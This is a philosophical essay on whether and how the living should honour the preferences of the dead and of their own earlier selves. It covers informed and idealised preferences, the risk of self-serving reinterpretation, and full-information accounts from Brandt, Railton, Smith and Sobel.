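# Idealising the preferences of past people: what they would have wanted had they known more, and the risk of self-serving bias

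## What it means to extend a past person's values

Executors carry out wills, trustees run charities under centuries-old deeds, and adults keep or break promises they made when they were young. In each case somebody acts on wishes that a person formed earlier and can no longer be asked about. Such wishes often rest on beliefs that later turn out to be false or incomplete, so people who act on them tend to ask what the person would have wanted had they known more. Working out an answer is called idealising the person's preferences. This can protect what the person cared about from a mistake of fact, but it can also give the living an excuse for doing what they already wanted to do.

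Austin Chen's *What We Owe the Past* (2022) uses an imagined case to argue that the living have obligations to the dead and to their own younger selves. An environmental conservationist, who cares above all about preserving species and ecosystems, dies and leaves a trust fund for saving rainforests. In 2100 her grandchildren, whose generation's great cause is cuteness, read the will and laugh. They have already covered the Earth with puppies, kittens, pandas, polar bears, rabbits and axolotls, along with whatever organisms those animals need for food, and have spent the rainforest money on wiping out 99.99 per cent of the world's species. Chen plainly expects readers to agree that the conservationist would feel betrayed.

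Much of the discussion that followed was about whether any such obligations exist, but one reader asked how the conservationist would have wanted other people to idealise her preferences. Perhaps she had always wanted individual animals to get what *they* want, and backed conservation because she thought it would bring that about. If so, the cute Earth might serve her aim better than the old one did. The reader suggested that this could be because the six species tend to be mammals with few offspring. When a species produces thousands of young, nearly all of them die early, often painfully, so a world with fewer such species might hold more happiness for each unit of suffering.

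The reader offered all of this as a "maybe", and it is less certain than it looks, because axolotls lay hundreds of eggs at a time and polar bears live on seals. But the conservationist's case does not depend on whether the reader is right about the biology. If she valued species only as a means, then whether her grandchildren betrayed her depends partly on facts about animal lives, some of which she may never have known.

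### From the stated wish to the informed one

A *past person* is someone who once held preferences and can no longer be asked about them. This includes the dead, whole earlier generations and, a little less obviously, one's own earlier self. A woman of forty can remember being seventeen, but her memory is a forty-year-old's, and she can no more question her seventeen-year-old self than she can a dead relative.

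A past person's *stated preference* is what they said or chose, given the beliefs they had at the time. For the conservationist, it is the instruction in her will. Her *informed preference* is what she would want if her factual beliefs were correct and complete. Her *idealised preference* is what she would want after some specified improvement, which may include new facts, better reasoning, exposure to moral arguments or even a change of character. An informed preference is the most modest kind of idealised preference. The *idealiser* is whoever works out the answer on the past person's behalf. The conservationist's grandchildren would be idealisers if they tried to work out what she would have wanted.

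Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates the difference between a stated preference and an idealised one. The paper is about taking account of the values of agents too far away to contact, so Oesterheld also has to decide which version of a person's values should count when the person is out of reach. In his example, Steve is holding a glass of clear liquid when a woman walks by, says she is very thirsty, and asks to drink from it, not knowing that the water is poisoned. Most people would say that Steve should not let her drink, since her stated preference for drinking would probably disappear once she learned about the poison, leaving an idealised preference not to drink.

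Steve's reasoning has several steps, any of which can fail in harder cases. He starts from what the woman said and identifies the belief behind it, that the water is safe. He works out that she wants the drink to quench her thirst, and that she presumably also wants to stay alive. Then he corrects the one belief, leaves her aims unchanged, and asks what would best serve them. The result is an informed preference in the strict sense, because he has not made her wiser or kinder, or won her over to a new moral view.

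It is also about as easy as such cases get. The woman has a single false belief, nobody disputes the fact that corrects it, and nearly everyone shares the aim that Steve attributes to her. Steve does not have to rely on his own reasoning, because he can say "that's poisoned" and see whether she still reaches for the glass. Nobody can check a past person's response in this way.

The conservationist's will amounts to the instruction "save the rainforests". It doesn't give her reason, and what she would have wanted had she known more depends on that reason. Suppose she wanted the forests saved for the sake of the individual animals living in them. If she learned that most of those animals have bad lives, she might want something quite different from a rainforest. Suppose instead that she valued the species themselves, and would have thought it a loss if the last tree frog of its kind died out,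 however pleasant the lives of the remaining animals. Then she could learn every fact about suffering in the wild and still want the forest. She might feel torn, but her reason for wanting it would still hold.

An idealiser therefore needs evidence from elsewhere. It would help to know whether she gave money to animal shelters as well as to nature reserves, how she talked about predators, and whether she would have accepted a well-run zoo or a frozen seed bank as a substitute for a forest. The grandchildren would learn far more from the answers than from rereading the will. They might also learn that she cared about both things and had never had to choose, in which case her stated preference may not correspond to any single informed one.

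The reader who raised the question added that the cute Earth might be better, in the conservationist's view, than the world she knew without being her ideal. That is a fair point, since a person ranks many outcomes and does not just pick a favourite. But I think it helps the grandchildren's case less than it appears to, because they could have spent the fund's money in many ways. To claim they acted on her informed preference, they would have to show that she would have ranked their choice above the other things the same money could have bought, including the rainforests.

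Moral arguments, as well as new facts, might have changed her mind. Oesterheld notes that people's preferences can shift when they meet a moral argument that contains no new facts, such as a thought experiment in which they choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. Such an argument might move even the conservationist who valued species for their own sake. But an idealiser who relies on one goes further than Steve, who corrected a belief and kept the woman's aims. The argument changes her aims, and somebody has to decide which arguments she hears.

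### Satisfying a preference that nobody feels

The conservationist is dead, so nothing that happens in 2100 can please or disappoint her. Several of Chen's critics thought this objection was decisive.

The difficulty arises because "satisfied" is ambiguous. A preference is satisfied in the *felt* sense when the person feels satisfied, and in the *logical* sense when the thing preferred comes about, whether or not anyone notices. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, for example, says explicitly that theories equating a person's wellbeing with the satisfaction of their desires use the logical sense. The conservationist wanted rainforests to survive, so her preference is satisfied in the logical sense if they do, but not if her grandchildren destroy them.

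A commenter on *What We Owe the Past* illustrated the point with a lawn. A friend who is out of town asks you to mow an elderly neighbour's grass. You agree, although you know that the friend will never find out whether you did it. Mowing the lawn fulfils the friend's wish without producing any feeling in the friend. If the friend unexpectedly dies the next day, it is hard to see how this could change whether you fulfilled the wish. A person can also feel satisfied when their wish is not fulfilled. The conservationist may have died content, sure that her money would go to the forests, but her contentment did not protect them.

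We need the logical sense of satisfaction to talk about informed preferences, even those of living people, because often nobody ever consciously has the informed preference. If Steve pours the water away without explaining, the woman leaves thirsty and annoyed. She never thinks "I don't want that water", so she feels no satisfaction, even though what she would have wanted had she known more is what happened.

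The distinction shows only that an attempt to satisfy the preferences of the dead can succeed or fail, not that anyone *ought* to make the attempt. One can accept that the logical sense is clear and still think, as some of the critics did, that it gives the living no reason to do anything.

### What the question is not asking

"What would she have wanted?" is easy to swap for a nearby question that is simpler to answer.

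One such question is what the person *predicted*. The conservationist may have known her grandchildren well enough to expect them to raid the fund, but that doesn't mean she approved, and the expectation might be why she went to a lawyer. Likewise, a devout seventeen-year-old may foresee losing her faith by thirty and hope that something prevents it. A subtler version of this mistake is to rely on a prediction of how the person's opinions *would have* developed. Had the conservationist lived to 2100 among her descendants, she might well have grown fond of the cute Earth, because people pick up the tastes of those around them. But a change caused by company and habit is weak evidence of what she would have wanted with her own aims and better information.

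What a person would have wanted is also distinct from what would have been *good for* them. The two are easy to confuse in the case of the poisoned glass, where not drinking is both what the woman would want and what is best for her. They differ when someone knowingly chooses what is worse for them. A smoker who fully understands the risks and carries on has an informed preference to smoke, however bad it is for him. The conservationist never meant the money to benefit herself, so asking what would have been best for her doesn't help an idealiser decide where the fund should go.

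Finally, an idealiser may look to what the person's society later came to value, and assume that she was on her way to the same view. *What We Owe the Past* is designed to resist this. In the discussion, its author explained that he had picked cuteness partly because it seems weird and unsympathetic, and that people of the past might find present-day views on gay marriage, or the present lack of concern for one's literal neighbours, just as unsympathetic. Whether a later generation's view is good evidence of what an earlier person would have been persuaded of depends on why the view spread. If people gave up an old practice because they discovered that it spread disease, their change of mind is decent evidence about what their great-grandparents would have wanted, since they too cared about not being ill. If the view spread because its opponents died and their children grew up with different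 tastes, it is hardly evidence.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Someone idealising a past person's preferences can fail that person by changing the preferences too little. Another commenter on the same essay imagined Alex, who at twenty reads about play pumps (children's roundabouts that pump water as they turn) and vows to give money to them every month. At thirty he learns that the charity does more harm than good. A short presentation on this would have stopped the younger Alex from making the vow, because his actual goal was to make the world a better place. If the older Alex kept paying, he would be following a wish that his younger self would have dropped if better informed. A third commenter pointed out that the example is a bit forced, since people can normally cancel a monthly donation. Dead donors cannot, so the problem is real for wills and endowments.

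The opposite failure is replacing the past person's wish with one's own. Oesterheld gives the example of a mother who reasons that everyone's idealised values would favour her son over all other children, because other people would put him first if they had spent as much time with him as she has. She may be right about how that time would affect them, but she has picked the one experience that leads to her own conclusion and called the result their considered view. Another parent could use the same reasoning to favour a different child.

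The conservationist's grandchildren could make either mistake. If she valued forests only for the sake of the animals in them, and most of those animals led miserable lives, a trustee who scrupulously kept buying rainforest would be failing her. But grandchildren who told each other, perhaps in complete sincerity, that "Grandma would have come round" would be failing her far worse if she valued the species themselves. The two cases are hard to tell apart because the grandchildren see the same will in both.

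The mistakes also differ in how easily anyone can catch them. When Alex keeps paying for play pumps, an outsider can compare Alex's vow with a report on what the pumps do. When the grandchildren say what their grandmother would have wanted, the only person who could contradict them is dead. One of Chen's critics complained that the essay was slanted, because readers already like conservation and find the cuteness project absurd, and suggested swapping the two. If the grandmother had instead left her money for covering the Earth in kittens, her grandchildren might have spent it on rainforests and explained that she would have agreed had she understood ecology. Many readers will find that explanation much easier to believe, although they know no more about this woman than about the first one.

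No simple rule lets a trustee avoid both risks. If he follows a dead donor's instructions to the letter, he won't attribute his own values to the donor, but he will keep funding play pumps until the money runs out, even if the donor would have stopped had she known more. Asking what the donor would have wanted allows him to stop funding the pumps, but he has to work out the answer himself, and he may mistake his own values for the donor's.

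## Why the preferences of the dead and of earlier selves might count

Working out what a past person would have wanted is only worth the trouble if there is some reason to act on the answer. A trustee who thinks the dead have no claim on anybody could spend the rainforest fund on whatever does most good now. The most direct argument against him comes from *preference utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that satisfies people's preferences to the greatest extent, with stronger preferences counting for more. It has three premises and a conclusion:

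1. Satisfying people's preferences is good, other things being equal.
2. Satisfaction here is logical, not felt.
3. The time at which someone holds a preference makes no difference to how much its satisfaction matters.
4. So it is good to satisfy the preferences of past people, as long as those preferences concern the present or the future.

The final restriction is there because most past preferences can no longer be satisfied. Nobody can now give a medieval farmer the harvest he wanted in 1350, but people can still look after his grave.

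The preferences of the dead can count even if satisfying preferences isn't the only thing that matters. In *Duties to the Dead*, Stemplowska holds that justice depends on several things, including wellbeing and autonomy, but must also give some weight to what people care about simply because they care about it. She reasons that each person has to decide what is valuable, and that ignoring what they decide would be disrespectful. She makes exceptions for racist projects, desires produced by injustice, and desires that people wish they did not have. Her example is a novelist whose manuscript has been stolen from the publisher. Returning it removes an obstacle to the novelist becoming a published author, whether or not she has since died.

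The obvious way to exclude the dead is to reject the second premise and count only felt satisfaction. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that this would also exclude many preferences of the living, such as his own desire for his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever learns that they are. Anyone who thinks such preferences matter in the living needs another reason to ignore them in the dead.

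Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* tests the premise about time with an imaginary wall. Alice and Bob pop into existence, live for two hours and die, and long afterwards somebody has to paint the wall a single colour. Alice wanted yellow all her life, while Bob wanted blue for the first hour and green for the second. Their desires were equally strong and well informed. If only a person's latest desire counted, green would be as good a choice as yellow. Bostrom thinks yellow is better, because it gives Alice everything she ever wanted for the wall, while green gives Bob only half. He counts each minute of wanting as one unit, so yellow gets 120 units, and blue and green get 60 each.

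He also argues from special relativity, according to which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. If only a person's most recent desire counted, what you owed them could depend on how fast you were travelling. This is a reason not to make the foundations of ethics depend on which moment is "now", but it gives little support to counting the preferences of the dead. Observers disagree about order only when the events are too far apart for light to have travelled from one to the other. Everyone will agree that the conservationist died before her grandchildren read her will. So a theorist could ignore the desires of people whose deaths lie in the causal past of an act without making anyone's duties depend on their speed.

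### Desires that their owner has given up

The premise about time looks much less plausible when the person is alive and now wants something else. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do for himself partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) quotes a similar example from R. M. Hare, who wanted to be an engine-driver when he was a small boy. If somebody offered him a job driving engines just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, it would seem odd to say that his boyhood ambition should count at all in his decision. Brandt treated this oddity as an objection to basing ethics on the satisfaction of desires, since the theory seems unable to explain it.

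A defender can reply that the boy's desire was weak because it was poorly informed, not because it was old. He knew very little about driving engines, or about the adult who would have to do it, so the job may never have been his informed preference. Bostrom allows the weight of a desire to depend on how well informed it is. A preference utilitarian needs this kind of reply because it gives a reason to set the desire aside without denying that past desires count.

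It won't deal with every abandoned desire, though. When Derek Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and he later lost the desire. He might have known perfectly well what a poet's life involved. Parfit's approach was to ask whether a desire is *conditional on its own persistence*. Someone who plans to go dancing on Saturday usually wants to go only if she still feels like it then. If she doesn't, there is no desire left to satisfy or frustrate, so she can stay at home without letting her earlier self down. Parfit thought that desires are typically like this when we expect their fulfilment to please us. His wish to be a poet was different because it did not depend on his still wanting it later. The devout seventeen-year-old who hopes that something will stop her losing her faith also has an unconditional desire, and she would be horrified to hear that it lapses once she stops believing.

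Rønnow-Rasmussen words the condition in two ways, and the difference matters when somebody dies. A man might want his ashes scattered at sea *provided he still wants it then*. Once he is dead he wants nothing, so the wish lapses, which can hardly be what people who write wills intend. Or he might want it *provided he has not come to prefer something else*, in which case the wish stands if he dies without changing his mind.

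Parfit's distinction therefore reduces the number of troublesome past preferences but, as Rønnow-Rasmussen argues, some remain. He imagines Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. Tom's sister used to be strongly against selling. She would now quite like him to sell, but less strongly than she once opposed it. If past and present preferences of the same strength count equally, Tom should keep the house, and his sister will be frustrated for the sake of a wish she no longer has. In a more extreme case, we have to choose between a world of living beings whose desires for pleasure are satisfied and a world that contains nobody, only the things its dead inhabitants had wanted. If the dead had wanted those things strongly enough, the theory favours the empty world.

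The natural compromise is to give past preferences less weight, but Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no justification for this within the theory. He also considers counting them only when they don't compete with the preferences of the living. He rejects this because he accepts G. E. Moore's view that something with intrinsic value has that value in every situation, whatever it competes with. Someone who doesn't share Moore's view could use past preferences as a tiebreaker, in which case Tom should sell, but people should still tend a grave when nobody minds. Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests instead treating the satisfaction of different preferences as different kinds of value and judging each case on its merits. He admits that a utilitarian, who needs to add everything up, can't do this.

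### A changed mind and an ended life

Tom's sister can still say what she wants now. An earlier self always has a successor like her, who has her own preferences and has to live with the result if other people act on the old ones. The successor's change of mind can also be evidence about the old preference. Alex stopped supporting play pumps because he found out what they do, which is some evidence of what his younger self would have wanted with the same information. The conservationist, by contrast, never changed her mind about rainforests, and her preference ended only because she died.

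Pettigrew denies that this difference is important. He describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped, without saying so, that she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, but it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's hope tip the balance. He compares her with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music. Blandine practised when she could have been with her friends, and also worked hard at school so that she would have another way to earn money. Two weeks ago her values changed, and she now wants to study particle physics at a university that would not have accepted her without that schoolwork. Pettigrew thinks Blandine may give some weight to her earlier self's wishes for the same reason that Roshni may give weight to her grandmother's.

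Blandine abandoned her old values, whereas the grandmother died with hers, but Pettigrew argues that Blandine's earlier selves never abandoned theirs. He thinks a person is something like a group whose members are her selves at different times. The earlier Blandines went out of existence still wanting music, just as the grandmother died still holding her values. He suggests that the two cases feel different because we think of a person's values as estimates of what is really valuable. We then assume that Blandine's present estimate already takes her earlier ones into account, so that counting them again would be a mistake, whereas Roshni has not yet taken her grandmother's estimate into account. Pettigrew rejects this picture of values, partly because it can't explain why the grandmother's sacrifices should make any difference. Someone else's opinion about the value of education is equally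 good evidence whether or not she gave up painting for you.

How far his answer succeeds depends on how separate the selves are. In *What We Owe Past Selves*, Munch sets out a definition based on Parfit's, in which a self is a run of stages in a life with strong psychological connections such as shared memories, intentions and character traits. Parfit's example is a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit great estates. He signs a document, revocable only with his wife's consent, that gives the land to the peasants, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. When the middle-aged landowner asks, she may reasonably feel that he can't release her from a promise she made to somebody else.

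By that definition Blandine is probably still the same self, because she lost an ambition two weeks ago but kept nearly all her memories and habits. The comparison with the dead works better for a forty-year-old whose beliefs, friends and aims have all changed since she was seventeen. Even then, her case differs from a dead person's because her life continues, and the forty-year-old has to live it, not the seventeen-year-old.

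The preferences of a dead person's earlier and later selves can conflict. Bostrom's example is a sailor called Simbad, who always wanted a burial at sea but decided in the last week of his life, while fully competent, that he would rather lie beside his wife in the churchyard. If longer-held desires weigh more, it seems he should be buried at sea. Bostrom suggests several ways to avoid that conclusion. Perhaps Simbad had wanted a fitting end all along and only changed his mind about what would be fitting, or perhaps his later wish was better informed. If every such explanation fails, Bostrom accepts that someone who cares only about satisfying desires should bury him at sea.

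### Duties without a preference theory

Many people who reject preference utilitarianism still think they owe the dead something. In *Do We Have Moral Duties to Past People?*, Scarre (2021) divides these duties into two kinds. *Inherited* duties fall on the living because of injustices their ancestors committed, such as enslavement or the theft of land. *Original* duties come from each person's own obligation to treat others as ends in themselves, and plausibly include keeping promises to people who have since died, protecting their reputations and honouring their wills.

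Both kinds face the *problem of the subject*. If death is the end of a person, nobody seems to be left for the living to wrong. One reply, which Munch takes from George Pitcher, is that the victim is the person as she was before she died. On this view, if Steve reads Viola's private diary two days after her death, he wrongs the living Viola who wanted it kept secret. Stemplowska accepts that the dead had preferences and no longer have them, but she thinks this leaves open whether justice should be concerned with the outcomes they cared about.

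The philosopher Lukas Meyer argues differently in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. He assumes that the dead have no interests or rights and that nothing can affect them, but argues that a duty can outlive the person who had the corresponding right. In his example, a man he calls Alfred Nobel wants to found a science prize but has never written this down. After an accident in remote mountains, he asks his friend Barbara to promise that his fortune will go to the prize, and she does so before he dies. Her promise gives him a right, while he is alive, that she keep it. That right rests partly on everyone's interest in being able to trust promises, especially those they won't be around to check. This reason is just as good after Nobel's death, so Barbara still has her duty although nobody now holds the right.

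Meyer's account avoids the problem of the subject, but it protects less than the preference argument does. If Nobel had never mentioned the prize to anyone, he would have wanted it just as much, but Barbara would have promised nothing. As far as we know, the conservationist's grandchildren made her no promises either.

Pettigrew thinks that obligations can arise without a promise. Under his Beneficiary Principle, people who have justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice must give some weight to the preferences of whoever made it. A daughter whose parents took second jobs to buy her an unfair social advantage has no such obligation. Kaczmarek and Beard defend a related idea in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* When someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, in the reasonable belief that it will let others achieve some greater good, those others wrong her if they don't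 promote that good.

Robert Nozick's objection to principles of this kind is that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that Nozick is objecting to enforcing such obligations, and that we have plenty of obligations nobody may enforce, such as not being unkind to our friends. He concedes that this reply is incomplete, because most obligations we never agreed to concern things we ought to want anyway, like rescuing a drowning child. An obligation to care about someone else's project is harder to justify. It also seems to be owed only to people who made sacrifices, so the grandchildren might owe something to the grandmother who helped raise them but nothing to an ancestor who had opinions and sacrificed nothing.

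### Honouring the past so that the future will honour us

People who feel no duty to the dead might still have a selfish reason to respect dead people's wishes, since they have wishes of their own and will also die. This argument has two forms that are easy to confuse.

The causal form is about keeping up a norm. Children who see their parents tend a grandparent's grave or carry out an inconvenient bequest learn that this is what people do, and later do the same for their parents. People also have a reason to save and to build things that last if they are confident that their wishes will be honoured after they die. If the living interpret the wishes of the dead to suit themselves, children presumably learn that too. But one person's example usually has little effect on a society's habits, and none if nobody sees it. Barbara was alone with Nobel in the mountains. If she could break her promise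 without anyone finding out, doing so would not weaken the norm.

The other form relies on what Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*. Suppose you play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Your copy will reason as you do and reach the same decision, so realistically you will either both cooperate or both defect. Some decision theorists conclude that you should cooperate. Oesterheld argues that the same reasoning can apply to agents who are merely similar to us and too far away to contact.

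Cooperation between generations runs in one direction, because the dead can't return a favour. But each generation will be in the same position relative to the next as its predecessors were relative to it. If later people reason about us roughly as we reason about our predecessors, our decision to honour past wishes is evidence that they will honour ours, even if they never learn what we did. So Barbara would have a reason to keep her promise even in secret, since people who would keep such promises are more likely to live in a world where others do too. Causal decision theorists reject this step because they hold that an act's consequences are only what it brings about, and Barbara's secret choice doesn't cause anyone else to make the same choice.

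Even if Barbara's reasoning is sound in principle, it may not apply widely. Hardly anyone in the past thought in these terms. We could still have reason to take part, because what matters to us is how our *successors* reason, but it is unclear whom the arrangement should benefit. If superrational reasoners would agree to help only others who reason as they do, medieval peasants and most people's great-grandparents get nothing from it. The similarity between decisions may also be quite weak. A person's own earlier self only partly shares her way of making decisions, and a stranger in 2100, with a different upbringing and different temptations, may share much less of it. Anyone who does take part also has to settle whose idealisation procedure to use, since a generation that honours its own rewritten version of past people's preferences gives later generations reason to rewrite its preferences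 in the same way.

A more practical objection is that there are better ways to get what you want after your death. You can spend the money while you are alive, bring up children who share your aims, write down your reasons, or pay an institution to carry on the work. Most of these still depend on later people cooperating, which even a wealthy founder can't guarantee. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Ancestor Worship is Efficient* quoted an account of New College, Oxford, which William of Wykeham founded in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered that they alone should stay if the college's income failed. When the account was written, the college had one chaplain and no clerks, and said two prayers for him a year.

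### How much deference?

In that post, the economist Robin Hanson himself argues that standard economic methods, taken literally, would give the wishes of ancestors very great weight. Cost-benefit analysis measures welfare by what people would pay to have their preferences satisfied, so it can count the preferences of the dead. It also uses interest rates to compare amounts of money at different dates. Hanson says that historical rates on nearly risk-free investments were consistently above 9 per cent a year from 3000 BC to AD 1350. One dollar compounding at that rate for 4,350 years grows to more than 10<sup>162</sup> dollars. By this method, we should be willing to spend up to that amount on something an ancestor in 3000 BC would have paid a dollar for.

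Hanson knows that giving distant ancestors as much weight as this calculation does would bankrupt us at once, and he doesn't think it would be close to a good deal for both sides. He blames high interest rates. Many arrangements in which people leave money to grow for centuries and then pay their descendants to remember their names or pray to their gods are not legally enforceable. If they were, he thinks, the funds would come to dominate the economy and push interest rates down, so the calculation would give distant ancestors far less weight. He concludes that we should enforce such deals and show ancestors more respect than we do.

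A simpler problem with the enormous figure is that an ancestor who would have paid a dollar didn't pay it, and can't pay it now. Compound interest shows what the dollar would have become if somebody had invested it and nobody had stolen or spent it, but no such fund exists. Hanson's argument is much stronger for a donor who actually set money aside on agreed terms, though much of that strength comes from the agreement.

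The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people used to defer to the dead far more than they do now. He thinks the dead have dropped out of the circle of moral concern, which complicates Peter Singer's picture of moral progress, in which the circle expands from the family to the nation, then to all humanity and to animals. People now neglect graves, he says, sell the family estate when the market peaks and can't name their great-grandparents. Greek and Roman families held land partly because their ancestors were buried in it, whereas later Europeans dug up Egyptian mummies and ground them into brown paint. Gwern also notes that the idea of moral progress can be convenient. If past people deserve a hearing only to the extent that they were moral, and we judge them by our own standards, we can ignore them whenever they disagree with us.

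Gwern's evidence is a collection of striking examples, not a measurement, and there are examples on the other side. The Blog of the APA (2025) observes that people still care whether others keep promises to the dead and fulfil their wishes. Gwern himself raises a further difficulty, taken from C. S. Lewis, that we stopped executing witches because we stopped believing in them, which is a change in factual belief and not a moral advance. Similarly, families who no longer leave food at a tomb may care about their dead as much as the Romans did, but not think that the dead eat.

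That explanation fits the food better than the sale of the estate. It may also fit Wykeham's prayers, if the fellows of New College gave them up because they stopped believing in purgatory. But Wykeham believed in it and paid for the prayers. To claim that they are still doing what he wanted, the fellows would have to say what he would have asked of a college if he had shared their view of the afterlife.

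## What a person would want with full information

If the fellows of New College tried to say what Wykeham would have asked for had he shared their view of the afterlife, they would be comparing the real bishop with an imaginary, better-informed one. Several philosophers have tried to specify what this imaginary person knows and what we should ask him. Most were writing about living people. They hoped to explain what makes something good for a person by starting from that person's own desires, and they needed a way to discount desires based on ignorance. Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Philosophers call theories of this kind *full-information accounts*.

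A seventeenth-century physician orders bleeding for patients with fevers because he wants to cure them. His teachers told him that fevers come from an excess or corruption of the body's humours, and that opening a vein lets the bad matter out. This is false for almost every fever he sees, and losing blood makes his patients weaker. Like the thirsty woman with the poisoned glass, he has a sensible aim and a false belief about how to achieve it, but nobody in 1650 could have explained fevers to him.

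### Brandt: desires that survive the facts

Brandt, who doubted that a person's old desires should guide him now, proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) to test a desire by exposing the person who has it to the facts. In this process, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, the person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when it could affect what he wants. Information is relevant if dwelling on it in this way would change the desire. Nobody may coax, flatter or threaten him, because Brandt wanted only the facts to influence the desire. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it.

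The physician wants to bleed people mostly as a means, so the desire should disappear as soon as he stops believing that bleeding works. Repeated exposure matters more if he has also become attached to the treatment itself, perhaps feeling after thirty years that a physician who doesn't bleed his patient is neglecting him. Brandt would have him repeatedly picture the people who got worse after he bled them and the people who recovered when he arrived too late to bleed them. If the feeling survived, Brandt would have to call it rational.

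But our physician could pass Brandt's test and carry on bleeding patients. As Rosati (1995) notes, Brandt requires a person to have only the information that is *available*, which for Brandt meant roughly the science of the person's own day and whatever publicly accessible evidence supports. The science of the physician's day recommended bleeding. In a book published in 1648, the Flemish chemist Jan Baptist van Helmont challenged his opponents to take several hundred people with fevers, divide them by lot, bleed one half and count the funerals. As far as historians know, nobody accepted the challenge, so the physician did not have evidence that could have been gathered at the time.

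Loeb (1995), quoted in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, objected that limiting the relevant information to the science of a person's day makes that person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. The restriction's one attraction for an idealiser is that it keeps the imaginary physician close to the man who existed. But it defeats much of the purpose of asking, because nobody in 1650 knew most of what a person of that time would have wanted to know about fevers.

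### Railton: the informed advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, removed the restriction and changed the question to what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, character and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would soon help and how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking them, and he would want Lonnie to want them.

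Railton takes the advisor's answers to give a ranking of the options open to the real person. For a person P with an informed counterpart P<sup>+</sup>, the ranking works like this:

x ≻<sub>P</sub> y  if and only if  P<sup>+</sup> would want P, placed as P is, to have x rather than y.

The left-hand side means "x is better than y for P". The phrase "placed as P is" is there because what the advisor wants for P can differ from what he wants for himself. The pseudonymous blogger crazy88 and a co-author illustrate this with someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but her informed counterpart has no wish to, because she already knows. If we asked the counterpart what she wanted for *herself*, we would conclude that checking the time has no value for the person who needs to check it.

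The physician's advisor knows about antibiotics and might prescribe them if he had a patient of his own, but he can't want P to prescribe them, because P has none. He would want P to keep patients cool, give them plenty to drink and not bleed them. He has no reason to run van Helmont's trial himself, since he knows how it would come out, but he might very much want P to run it. He also has to consider how other people would react to what P does. If families dismiss a physician who won't bleed and send for one who bleeds more heavily, the advisor may want P to take a little blood for show.

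Railton was defining what is good *for* someone, but the physician's wish is about his patients. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that full-information accounts usually allow that some of a person's informed desires have nothing to do with their own good. The physician, for example, might knowingly risk his life to treat people with plague. To find his informed preference rather than his interest, we have to count those desires too and read "better for P" as "what P would rather have happen".

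Railton also holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because of the advisor's opinion. Those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would give the advice he does. This helps with past people, because there can be a truth about what the physician would have wanted even though an informed version of him never existed. But the relevant facts include how he ranked his patients' comfort against their survival, and his reputation against both, and few people leave a record of such rankings.

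### Smith: the fully rational advisor

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also asked what an improved version of a person would want the actual person to do, but he improved the person's reasoning as well as their information. The improved person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes trying to make one's desires more coherent and easier to justify as a set, by dropping some and acquiring others. Smith also expected fully rational people to end up wanting the same things, which many philosophers doubt.

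He later used a squash player, a character he borrowed from Gary Watson, to show why advice differs from setting an example. The player has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. But the rational version would want the furious player to leave the court, because he might hit someone if he walked over.

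Smith's advisor agrees with Railton's about bleeding. They might differ if the physician tries untested remedies on charity patients before offering them to paying patients. He could know every fact about the remedies and still prefer this arrangement. Smith's advisor would look for a principle that explains why the paying patients deserve more caution, given that the physician says he wants all his patients cured. If the advisor found none, he might want P to treat both groups alike. But the physician could have become equally consistent by caring less about the poor, so the result is no longer just an informed preference. It also depends on somebody's decision that compassion should outweigh rank.

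In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) argues that his 1994 book was wrong about how reason can criticise desires for things people want for their own sake, and he looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent. So an idealiser who wants to correct the physician's aims as well as his medical beliefs can't take the 1994 account as settled.

### Knowing a life from within

Railton's advisor has to compare everything P might want, including whole ways of life. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single mind could do this. He thought that some lives can only be judged by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another the way someone who lives it would. For example, an advisor who has already tried many first kisses can't discover what the next one would be like for somebody who has never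 kissed anyone.

The most promising repair Sobel considered was amnesia, in which the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that remembering a life is not like living it. Suppose the physician's advisor has been a devout monk and then a cheerful atheist. When both sets of memories return, he has to judge the monk's prayers from a point of view the monk never had. Sobel added that the process might drive the advisor insane. Even without this process, a person's outlook changes over the years, so P has a different advisor for each moment of his life, and they may disagree.

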